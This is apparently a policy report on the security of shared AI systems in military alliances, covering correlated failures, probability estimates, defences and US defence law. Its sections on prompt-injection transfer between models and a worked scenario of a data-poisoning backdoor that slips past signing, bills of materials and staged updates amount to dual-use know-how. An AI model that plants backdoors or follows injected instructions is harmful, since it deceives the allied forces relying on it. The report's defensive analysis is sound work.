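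Commercial data makes it easier for an attacker who cannot reach any military system to spread a compromise between allies. Zuber and Herr warn that commercial and open-source data are vulnerable to manipulation and deception, and call for careful validation and human oversight. NATO's Maven is meant to let countries add their own tools to "a shared foundation of common, validated data", according to Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability*. Common data saves every country from repeating the same checks, but an error the checks miss reaches everyone who relies on the data.

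Faster targeting also leaves less time to check information. Zuber and Herr cite a Ukrainian account that Delta cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from about 72 hours to roughly two minutes. David said his team was working to connect sensors and weapons across countries in a similar way. An analyst with two minutes instead of three days will mostly have to believe what is on the screen rather than ask an ally for the original pictures.

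Developments Today's *NATO sees governance, not data supply, as the bottleneck* reports the views of Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, on when to trust an ally's AI output. Lynch says the receiving ally would need to know which model produced the output, what data shaped the model, what assumptions its makers documented and what confidence threshold a finding must meet before the model reports it. This information would help the commander at the crossroads see that two reports came from the same model, but it would not expose a backdoor that the model's makers had missed.

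### The security case for common standards

Incompatible systems would not make allies safer. Forces that cannot exchange warnings or targets have a serious problem even when nobody attacks their software. Fourteen types of howitzer do not share a single point of failure, but somebody has to find and fix the faults in each type and supply the right parts. Fourteen command systems would also have to be maintained separately, and a small country may have few people able to do that.

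A common product or standard lets allies share this work. When one ally finds a vulnerability, it can warn the others in terms they immediately understand, and one patch may serve them all. A shared patch only helps if it works and every ally installs it. The TETRA fix apparently didn't work, and NATO's lack of power over its members makes it uncertain that they would all install a patch. Someone CEPA interviewed said that agreeing on a new standard takes about two years, which is very slow when attackers already know about the flaw.

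More users can also mean more people looking for flaws, if they are allowed to look. TETRA's algorithms were secret, which is a large part of why they were in use for more than two decades before Midnight Blue published its findings. ETSI later made the algorithms public. Researchers could examine MCP from the start and demonstrated weaknesses within months.

ECFR wants NATO's common software to be open to inspection by every participating government, with a multinational authority in charge of certification and updates. It compares this to how the Linux Foundation maintains the core of Linux. Open inspection would address the complaint that Europeans cannot check the American drone architecture. However, the XZ Utils backdoor showed that open code still needs people with the time to read it. An authority that distributes updates to every ally would also be an attractive target.

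Standards can also make faulty parts easier to replace. If an air force discovers a backdoor in its drones' autonomy software, A-GRA should let it install another company's program and keep flying the same aircraft. The US Air Force says such a swap takes hours rather than months. If the software worked on only one aircraft, the air force might have to choose between flying with the backdoor and grounding the aircraft. Even with A-GRA, a swap would require the air force to have bought and tested a second program beforehand, and it may prefer to spend that money on more aircraft.

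A common message format does not require common AI. Link 16 specifies how to express a track, but one country can find the target with a neural network and another with a conventional radar program. Both can use Link 16 without having the same backdoor. NATO's Maven could preserve some of this variety because it accepts different models, although two models with different names may be built on the same base model.

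Lynch has called for NATO and its commercial partners to use one common AI model and interface. A common model would make outputs easier to compare and spare allies many disputes over whose answer to believe. But allies would lose the variety of models that a common format allows, and any backdoor in the shared model would expose every ally's analysis. A common interface alone could give allies most of the information he wants them to have about each other's models, and countries could keep using different models.

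## Estimating how far a shared weakness spreads

Whether allies should use one common model, as Lynch proposes, or several different ones depends partly on how often each choice would go wrong and how badly. A worked example can at least show what the answer depends on. This one assumes an alliance of 32 members, the size of NATO, in which attackers have a 5 percent chance each year of compromising any given AI component. The 5 percent is a round number chosen for the arithmetic, not an estimate, and the example's other probabilities are also assumptions.

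### One component or many

Suppose each member uses a different component, and a break-in at one supplier doesn't change the chance of a break-in at another. The average number of members hit in a year is 32 × 0.05 = 1.6. The chance that all 32 escape is 0.95^32, or about 19 percent, so the chance that attackers hit at least one is about 81 percent. They would hit five or more in only about 2 percent of years, and the chance that they hit half the alliance in the same year is less than one in a trillion.

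If all 32 members use the same component, the average is still 1.6 members hit a year, but all 32 are hit in five years out of 100 and none in the other 95. An alliance can rely on its other members if one or two lose their targeting software, but not if all 32 lose it at once.

Real alliances probably fall in between. If four suppliers each served eight members, attackers would have a 19 percent chance of hitting at least one group of eight and a 1.4 percent chance of hitting at least two groups, which is half the alliance or more.

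These estimates assume that a shared component is as easy to compromise as a separate one. It may be easier, because attackers will spend more on a more valuable target, or harder, because 32 countries can pool their money to test it. If pooling cut the yearly risk to 2 percent, the average number of members compromised each year would fall to 0.64, compared with 1.6 for separate components. There would still be a 2 percent chance each year of all 32 members being compromised at once.

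### Failures with a common cause

Separate components can fail together if they have something in common. Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen trace to K. N. Fleming in 1975 in *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU. The model splits a component's failure probability Q into two parts. A share β of Q comes from causes that make every component in the group fail at once, and the rest, (1 − β)Q, comes from causes that make only that component fail.

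Assume β = 0.2. Each member then has a 4 percent yearly chance of a compromise of its own, and the alliance has a 1 percent yearly chance of one that hits all 32 members. The chance that at least one member is hit falls only a little, to 73 percent. The chance that half or more are hit rises from almost zero to 1 percent.

| Arrangement (all inputs assumed) | Average members hit per year | Chance that at least one is hit | Chance that half or more are hit |
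|---|---|---|---|
| 32 independent components | 1.6 | 81% | under one in a trillion |
| 32 components, β = 0.2 | about 1.6 | 73% | 1% |
| Four components, eight members each | 1.6 | 19% | 1.4% |
| One shared component | 1.6 | 5% | 5% |

A modest β therefore barely changes the average, but it creates a real possibility that the whole alliance will be hit in the same year, even with 32 different components. Industrial engineers usually work with values below 0.2. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, a checklist in an international safety standard gives values from 0.005 to 0.1, depending on the type of equipment, and an older checklist goes up to 0.3. But those checklists are for equipment such as sensors and valves that isn't under deliberate attack. An attacker who wants to hit several allies will look for whatever they have in common, so β for deliberate attacks could easily be higher.

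The model is also crude, since it assumes a common cause hits everyone or no one. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses a more detailed model in its own risk assessments, with separate probabilities for two components failing together, three failing together and so on. Analysts calculate those probabilities by counting past failures of each size. The NRC's 2025 handbook still describes the beta-factor model as useful where such data are scarce, as they are for allied AI.

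The NRC's staff reviewed 341 common-cause failures at nuclear plants from 1989 to 2021 and found, in a preliminary count, that only about 10 percent involved similar components in different reactor units. Most were confined to one unit. Separate organisations with separate maintenance, such as the armies in an alliance, may therefore share fewer failures than a single β would suggest. In 1998, however, pumps at the Sequoyah plant failed together because they all used similar packing, even though electric motors drove some and a steam turbine drove another. Two AI products from different companies can likewise share a weakness if both build on one open-weight model.

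### Spread over connections

The beta-factor model leaves out compromises that spread from one force to the next. Rausand and Lundteigen treat these cascading failures as a separate type, and estimating them requires a separate calculation.

Let k be the number of onward links from each compromised force, and t the chance that the compromise crosses a given link before somebody stops it. Each compromised force then compromises R = kt others on average. Assume three links and a 20 percent chance of crossing each, so R = 0.6. The first force passes the compromise to 0.6 others on average, those pass it to 0.36 more, and so on. The average outbreak is

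1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R),

which comes to 2.5 members, including the first. If the chance of crossing a link rises from 20 to 30 percent, R becomes 0.9 and the average outbreak reaches 10 members. A small mistake in estimating t can therefore produce a large mistake in the forecast.

Once R reaches 1, the sum has no limit. Each round of the outbreak is on average at least as large as the one before, until somebody cuts the links or no uncompromised forces remain. The formula assumes an endless supply of uncompromised forces, so it overestimates the damage to an alliance of 32 as R approaches 1.

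Outcomes also vary widely around the average. With three links and a 20 percent chance of spread across each, 51 percent of outbreaks never leave the first force (0.8³ = 0.512). An alliance could see several intrusions fail to spread and wrongly conclude that its links were safe.

New partners in a mission network raise k. If a country's onward links double from 10 to 20, t must halve to keep R the same. Links are also unevenly distributed. A common headquarters might connect to all 32 members, even if most members had few links to each other. With t at 10 percent, a compromise there would reach about three of them directly.

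### When diversity makes things worse

If the links are so open that any compromise eventually reaches everyone, using different components makes the whole alliance more likely to be hit. With 32 different components it is hit in 81 percent of years, compared with 5 percent, as before, with one shared component, because the attacker only has to get into one of the 32 and can choose the weakest.

Less extreme links have a smaller effect in the same direction. If members use separate components, the average number hit at R = 0.6 rises from 1.6 to about 4 (1.6 × 2.5), or slightly fewer because some outbreaks would overlap. If they all share one component, the average stays at 1.6 because any compromise of that component already hits every member.

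This only applies to compromises that can cross between different products, such as a stolen password or a false report in the correct format. A backdoor in one country's vision model stays in that model, and malware that relies on a particular flaw cannot spread to a system without it. Using different components lowers t for these last two kinds of compromise, as well as preventing a common failure.

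The choice also depends on what an alliance most fears. If ten intrusions that each hit one member are as bad as one that hits ten, it should focus on the average number of members compromised, and different components behind open links do badly on that measure. If it mainly fears losing everything in the first hour of a war, different components are worth a good deal, provided the links between them are narrow. Buying different products while leaving the networks open gives attackers more products to target and still lets a compromise spread, which is one reason to consider network segmentation alongside diversity.

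### Separately written programs share mistakes

The figure of less than one in a trillion depends entirely on the assumption that components fail independently. Engineers once hoped to use the same assumption to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the theory that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

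Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Students who had never met made the same mistakes. For example, several forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

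Knight and Leveson concluded that diversity could be less effective than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. They had tested one small program and acknowledged that the result might not extend to others. They studied accidental faults rather than attacks, but attackers exploit faults, so if separately written programs contain the same one, whoever finds it has a way into all of them.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts yielded a program that passed the 200 tests. These programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, when about 115 such cases were expected. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake, which appeared in all three languages and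 across several agent systems. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of the failures behind the single-program average, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. Voting had removed the errors unique to one program but left those that many programs shared. For an alliance, this suggests that using different products protects well against one very bad supplier but much less well against a flaw common to the whole industry.

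*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the vote achieved less than 30 percent of that expected gain. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt, so "diverse" software that a contractor produces with a single coding assistant offers little protection against shared failures.

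### Models that are wrong together

Allies might also use different models to check each other's analysis. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a hiring task. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. One Google model and one model from the American company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

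That is inconvenient for armed forces, which will naturally all want the most accurate models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much nine models from seven developers were worth as a panel. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics,

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

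where n is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, nine models carried about 2.2 independent votes. If 32 allies each ran a different model and the errors were equally correlated (another assumption), the formula would give them about 2.4. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always. A commander should therefore be less impressed by unanimous software than by unanimous scouts.

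Kohli's best single model did about as well as the panel or better on every data set. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84 percent, while the best model scored 91 percent.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance is

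p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Accuracy mattered more than model family in determining how often two models made the same mistake. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. If each model accepts 10 percent of false claims, two independent models would both accept a false claim 1 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent for models from different families and 4.2 percent for models from the same family. Halving both models' error rates would reduce the same-family figure to 2 percent if the correlation stayed the same. In the measurements, switching to a different family lowered the rate of shared mistakes from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

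None of these experiments used military data, and a vision model that detects tanks may behave quite differently from a language model that answers questions. They also measured only unintentional errors. Two models can share a blind spot without sharing a backdoor, so it would be wrong to use Kohli's 0.391 as β.

### Attacks that work on several models

Evidence about deliberate attacks is more mixed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to fool agents by hiding instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on every model.

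The 44 attacks in the selection that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against the others between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the less resistant models, never succeeded against Opus. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, reports the same asymmetry and adds that models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses.

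In an alliance, t would therefore depend on which member's agent the attacker starts with. Text that fools the best-protected member's agent would probably fool many of the others, but text developed against the weakest member's agent may not work on any other. The competition probably overstates the danger somewhat, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, and they knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker usually would.

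Attacks that software generates seem to transfer less well between models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took strings of text tuned to fool a small Qwen model and tried them on other models. They worked roughly a quarter to a third of the time on other Qwen models, up to 7.7 percent of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks may transfer poorly even within a model family. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attacks developed against one generation of Google's Gemma produced harmful answers from another only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of the time.

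The difference probably arises because a person writes a plausible lie that might fool any model trained to follow instructions, while a program finds an odd string of characters that suits one model's weights. Using different models therefore protects reasonably well against attacks generated by a program, but poorly against those written by a person.

A planted backdoor is different because it normally exists only in the model that learned it and in that model's copies or descendants. However, several developers could train on the same poisoned web pages, which could plant the same backdoor in each company's models. How often this would happen is important for estimating β, but none of these experiments measured it.

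### The missing numbers

Nobody seems to have published the inputs to these calculations for a military alliance. The yearly chance of a compromise is unknown, partly because victims keep attacks secret and some are never discovered. There is no β for allied AI systems, and even the NRC, with decades of failure reports, says it needs more research before it can calculate one across reactor units. There is also no public list of which allied forces use the same base models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the imagined alliance should have four groups of eight or one group of 30.

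The numbers for spread would be easier to get. Allies could count k from their own network records. They could estimate t in exercises by giving a friendly team one member's stolen password and recording how many other members' systems the team reached before somebody noticed. The result would apply only to that team and that network configuration, and a determined enemy might reach more systems. But an alliance that found R close to 1 in an exercise would know that it had little margin, whatever the yearly chance of a compromise.

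## Technical ways to contain a compromised component

Suppose one company supplies the vehicle-marking tool to three allied forces, A, B and C. Every month it sends them a new version of the image-recognition model, trained on 500,000 aerial pictures that an outside firm labels. Someone bribes a worker at that firm, who adds a painted mark to the vehicles in 1,000 pictures and deletes those vehicles' labels. Assume this is enough to plant a backdoor. The June update finds ordinary vehicles as well as before but misses those with the painted mark. The company doesn't notice, and all three forces install the update.

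Most of the usual defences would let this update through, though several would limit the damage or speed up the recovery.

### Records of the training data

A provenance record shows where data came from and who has changed it since. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with other American agencies and agencies from Australia, Britain and New Zealand, recommends keeping the record in a database that people can add to but not edit. Anyone who changes the data signs the change with a cryptographic key. Before every training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and stops if the check fails.

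A signed record of every change to the training data should expose an outsider who breaks in and alters labels. It won't stop a bribed worker who has a valid key, because the database accepts that worker's deletions as ordinary corrections. The record helps once someone suspects the worker, because it shows which labels that person changed and which versions of the model were trained on them. The NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that the training data contains nothing known to be compromised, but a company unaware of the deletions could sign one honestly.

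A second person could recheck a random sample of labels. A sample of 1,000 pictures would contain two poisoned ones on average, and none about 14 percent of the time (0.998^1000). But if 1 percent of the labels are honest mistakes, the sample would also contain about ten of those, and the checker would have to notice that two of the dozen errors involve the same painted mark. Having two people label every picture would work better but cost roughly twice as much.

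Pictures from the web need a different check because some large public data sets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys a lapsed address can replace the picture there. NSA says that buying enough addresses to poison such a data set often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. The remedy is also cheap. The curator publishes a checksum for each picture, and developers discard any download that doesn't match. Checksums don't catch pictures that were already malicious when the curator listed them. Material that a program gathers from the web has no curator, and for foundation models NSA calls filtering out malicious data "a best-effort endeavor".

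The guidance's suggestion to add clean data until the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples now looks doubtful. Five months after the guidance came out, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean examples barely weakened their attack.

### Signed files

To sign a model, the publisher computes a checksum for every file in the release and signs the list of checksums with a private key. The customer recomputes the checksums and uses the publisher's public certificate to confirm who signed the list. This catches changes made after signing and fake models posted under a familiar name. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced an open-source tool that can sign models of any size or format. NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue, including a vision model for dashboard cameras.

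A signature helps only if it covers everything in the release and the customer checks it. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), customers who download NVIDIA's models still have to set up that check themselves. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings files, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole bundle and verifying the signature when the model runs would stop that attack.

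The June update would pass, because the company really did make it. SolarWinds' customers had the same problem with their genuine updates.

The developer's signature may also not cover the file that a soldier uses. Engineers often have to compress a model to fit it on a drone's small onboard computer, which they do by storing each weight less precisely. The original signature doesn't match the compressed file. Whoever compressed the model can sign the new file, but that proves only who made it, and a dishonest contractor could sign a backdoored one.

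A buyer can get around this by repeating the compression and comparing the results. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked at 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression exactly, partly because the file format has no field for the software environment. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in one popular 4-bit format from the published information alone. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

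A defence ministry could write those settings into a contract. But an exact repeat would also reproduce any backdoor in the original weights, so the June update would pass this check too.

Checking a model's integrity also takes time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that current methods must measure the whole model again after even a minor change, and that signing becomes much more complicated when several organisations adapt the same model. Three forces that each adjust their own copy every month would face both problems.

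### Bills of materials

An AIBOM, the AI version of a software bill of materials (SBOM), lists models and data sets as well as software parts. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published minimum contents for AIBOMs (G7, 2026). France's agency, ANSSI, already expects to revise them as the technology changes, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaces an American version from 2021.

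AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) are often incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated AIBOMs from the public pages of 97,940 models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Every AIBOM identified its model, but only 39 percent named any data set. The scores reflect only what publishers chose to disclose publicly, and a defence ministry can demand more as a paying customer. Someone must still compile the information. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports a trial at a large software company in which automatic tools filled in 40 percent of the fields for other companies' models.

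Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre recommend AIBOMs as a defence against backdoors. A perfect AIBOM for the June update would name the annotation firm and its data set, but nothing in it would look wrong. It would become useful once someone discovered the fraud. If B did so in August, A and C could search their own AIBOMs for the same data set and might find it in another product, perhaps a drone from a different company. Without AIBOMs, they would have to ask every supplier and wait for answers.

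The G7 agencies themselves call an AI bill of materials "not sufficient" by itself and want buyers to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. But a scanner checks the list only against known problems, so it would have missed this one in June, when nobody knew about it.

### Staged updates and rollback

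In a staged update, the supplier sends the new version to a few devices first, then to the rest if no problems appear. Staging would have limited the crashes from CrowdStrike's faulty update to a small number of computers. New Zealand's NCSC and its partner agencies advise users to keep a registry of approved model versions and to test each new version before adding it.

A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, so waiting would reveal nothing about the June update. Monitoring would not help before then either. NSA tells operators that a slow decline in performance probably means conditions have changed since training, while an abrupt change suggests an attack, but the June update would show neither sign until the first marked vehicle appeared.

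Staging could still prevent all three forces from being blinded at once. If A installs the update in June, B in July and C in August, an enemy that attacks in late June is still visible to B and C. A patient enemy would wait until September, but enemies can't always choose when a war starts. Staging would also leave C without the update's fixes for two months.

The forces could also run the older version alongside the new one. New Zealand's NCSC suggests comparing models trained on different data, because a poisoned model's answers may stand out. If A ran the May and June versions on the same video, their results would differ at the first marked vehicle. Running both roughly doubles the computing needed, which may be too much for a drone. A good update should also find vehicles that the old version missed, so analysts would have to sort through many harmless differences. If the worker had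 started in April, both versions might make the same mistake about marked vehicles.

If a model's June update contains a backdoor that makes it falsely report roads as empty, a force can quickly return to the May version once the backdoor is found, provided it has kept the old weights and settings and has permission to use them. Going back doesn't correct the false reports the June version has already sent, and an ally may have trained its own model on them.

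### Barriers within and between networks

Segmentation divides a network into parts and controls the traffic between them. Zero-trust access checks the user, the device and the permission for every request, even from inside the network. NSA recommends zero trust for the systems developers use to process AI data. New Zealand's NCSC recommends putting AI hardware on a segmented network, and administrators on a separate network with its own logins and audits.

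These measures would have addressed the worst finding about the Army's NGC2 prototype, which was that any authorised user could reach all the data. They also reduce t, the chance that a compromise crosses from one force to the next. If the June update had carried malware, segmentation might have kept it inside A's video system. But segmentation doesn't stop the poisoned model from reporting an empty road, because the model has permission to read the video and sends its report through the proper channel.

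The burden of controlling what passes between networks is mostly administrative. Somebody has to write a rule for each type of transfer and update it as people change jobs. An officer who needs an ally's pictures in the middle of the night may find that nobody has approved the request.

Allies can also place a guarded gateway between their national networks. It blocks any message that lacks an approved format or a classification label allowing release to the receiving country. Some gateways use hardware that can carry data in only one direction. A gateway that passes only short, fixed-format messages, such as the position and type of a vehicle, leaves an attacker very little room to hide malicious code. If it also passes documents and free text, it may let through hidden instructions for an ally's AI agent.

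A's report that the road is empty would satisfy all these rules, and B and C would receive it. Gateways could help more if allies required every report to name the model and version used to produce it, which is part of what Lynch says a receiving ally needs to know. B could then find and withdraw every report from the June version. The main drawback is delay, particularly if a person has to review free text before release. This is a serious problem when forces are trying to attack within minutes of finding a target, as in Ukraine.

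### Limits on what a model can read or trigger

An armed force can give a model only the access it needs. The vehicle-marking tool needs to read video and write marks on a screen, but not to open personnel files, change its own settings or send orders to a gun. These limits matter more for AI agents. In May 2026, CISA and its foreign partners published guidance on agents that lists privilege escalation among the risks (CISA, 2026). Privilege escalation happens when an intruder or a program gains more access than anyone meant to give it.

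Tight limits make an agent less convenient to use, since an agent that can't open files can't summarise them, but they work well against a model that tries to do something it shouldn't. Requiring a person to approve every strike also provides some protection if a model mistakes a school bus for a tank. Approval doesn't help against the June update, which does its damage by leaving vehicles unmarked, because the reviewer has no mark to reject.

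Somebody therefore has to look at pictures the model marks as empty. A drone that saves one picture a second produces 3,600 an hour, and a random 1 percent of those is 36 pictures. If marked vehicles were in view for 200 seconds, that 1 percent sample would include at least one picture of them about 87 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^200). Checking the sample takes little work and may be the best chance of catching the June update in use, but it depends on the analyst recognising the vehicles and looking before anyone acts on the report.

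### Replaceable models behind a shared policy layer

The company's tool would be less of a problem if the three forces could stop using its model. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose building military systems that make this possible. Their concern is mainly political. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon convinced them that a supplier can limit what an army does by changing a model, restricting its use or withdrawing it.

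In one design, commercial models produce only analysis, in a common format. A separate layer that the state owns assigns each task to a model and determines what happens if that model is unavailable. It also contains the rules for when a person must review an answer and records which model and version produced each one. No model can trigger an action with serious consequences by itself.

Wei and Shu suggest that allies standardise this policy layer and let each country choose its own models. The allies would agree on how to record the origin of data, apply restrictions, keep logs and obtain human approval.

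They also suggest that buyers test whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. An armed force could try this in an exercise by switching off one supplier's model for a day. The test is of little use without a time limit, because the six months or so that the Pentagon spent moving its classified work off Claude might be acceptable for logistics but disastrous for air defence.

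In the imagined case, the policy layer would not detect the backdoor. After B discovered it, the three forces could send their video to another company's model, perhaps within hours if they had already tested and authorised one. That company would need to be one that had not used the same annotation firm. Without a replacement ready, the forces would have to go back to the May version or watch the video themselves. Keeping a second model ready means paying for it and testing it even if nobody ever needs it.

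The shared layer could also become a common weakness. If all three allies installed the same program to run it, a compromise of that program would affect every model behind it. The allies would be safer if they agreed only on the specification and each wrote their own program, although TETRA showed that a specification can also be flawed, and separately written programs often share mistakes.

The proposal is sensible, but it is an architectural argument with no field results. Wei and Shu call it "conceptual rather than experimental", and they do not disclose the internal methods of their framework. They leave future research to measure how well such a system copes with losing a model, and how it performs when communications are poor and an enemy is trying to deceive it.

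### Separate military models

Khlaaf and colleagues go further and propose separating military models from commercial ones. A model built only for military use, from documented data, would avoid the untraceable web data and anonymous labour they object to. No company could change or withdraw it for commercial reasons, and an enemy could not download the same weights to look for weaknesses.

Much of the supply chain would stay the same. The military developer would probably still buy commercial chips and use many of the same free software libraries. Khlaaf and colleagues observe that, apart from what it learns from data, an AI system consists of familiar hardware and software. They also concede that a military-only model would still sometimes be inaccurate, and that an attacker could still extract some of its training data by studying its answers. The developer's staff could also still make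 mistakes or take bribes.

Separation would be easiest for narrow tools. A vehicle-marking model doesn't need general abilities, and Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which models built for one purpose did better at their task than general ones. The three forces could train the model on their own pictures, labelled by soldiers. That would have kept the bribed worker out, though somebody could try to bribe a soldier instead. It would also take soldiers away from other work. If the allies pooled their pictures to share the labelling, one force's poisoned labels could reach all three.

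A general language model is much harder to separate. If a military developer trained one on the same web text, it would import the same poisoned data. A model trained without that text would have far less to learn from and would almost certainly be worse. Khlaaf and colleagues don't estimate how much worse it would be or how long it would take to build, and there seems to be no public test comparing models trained with and without the web text.

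Speed is also a problem, because commercial developers replace their best models every few months, while a defence ministry would have to train, test and authorise each new version itself. Michael's warning that any single supplier can fall behind applies to a government laboratory too. If all the allies adopted that laboratory's model to share the expense, they would again depend on one component.

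The case for separation is therefore strongest for narrow models that help choose targets, where a small model may be good enough, and weakest for office work. Intelligence analysis falls in between, because a poisoned summary could mislead a commander, but a much weaker model could miss a warning.

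## Security requirements for suppliers in United States defence law

A supplier that pays two people to label every training picture has higher costs than a rival that pays one, and the customer cannot see the difference in the finished model. Armed forces that want such precautions therefore usually have to require them. In the United States, such requirements often start in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Kraus observed in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the NDAA.

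### How a rule reaches a supplier

A section of the NDAA usually orders the Secretary of Defense to write a policy or a framework of security standards, and rarely binds a contractor directly. Officials then turn the framework into clauses in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's additions to the general federal contract rules. Contracting officers put those clauses into contracts. A supplier generally doesn't have to follow the rule unless its contract contains such a clause.

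The department checks that suppliers comply through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers contractors that handle certain categories of regulated data, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Depending on how sensitive the data is, a contractor either assesses itself or undergoes an outside assessment. It must also pass the requirement on to subcontractors that handle the same data.

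Requiring suppliers to pass security duties on to their subcontractors matters a great deal for AI. If a clause required the maker of the vehicle-marking tool to keep signed records of every label change and to pass that duty on, its annotation firm would have to keep the records too. Without the second requirement, the maker could hold a valid certificate while buying labels from a firm that no assessor had visited.

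Some purchases fall outside this route. The CMMC rules that the department finalised in 2025 exempt contracts solely for off-the-shelf products. The Army's agreement with Anduril for the NGC2 prototype was an "other transaction", a type of deal to which ordinary procurement rules mostly don't apply, so a new DFARS clause would not automatically apply to one.

### What sections 1512 and 1513 require

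The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, which concerns the department's own use of AI, requires a cybersecurity and governance policy for every AI system in the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The policy must address counterfeit parts, data poisoning, unauthorised access and jailbreaks (inputs that bypass a model's safeguards).

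AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which concerns suppliers, requires the Secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. The framework must cover supply-chain risks such as counterfeit parts and data poisoning, tampering by adversaries, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The section mentions insider threats only in connection with the department's own workforce, so a bribed worker at an annotation firm would have to be covered under poisoning or tampering.

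The section's definition of covered technology includes any AI system the department acquires, along with the source code, model weights, training methods, training data and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy. Officials could therefore write requirements for the labels used to train the vehicle-marking tool as well as for the tool itself.

The definition of a covered entity is narrower, covering only those with "a contract or other agreement" with the department under which they develop, deploy, store or host covered AI. An integrator and its cloud host would normally qualify. An annotation firm hired by the integrator would not, because it has no agreement with the department. It would have duties only if the integrator had to pass them on. Duties would be even harder to impose on the developer of an open-weight model, because an integrator that downloads the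 model may have no negotiated contract with the developer in which to include them.

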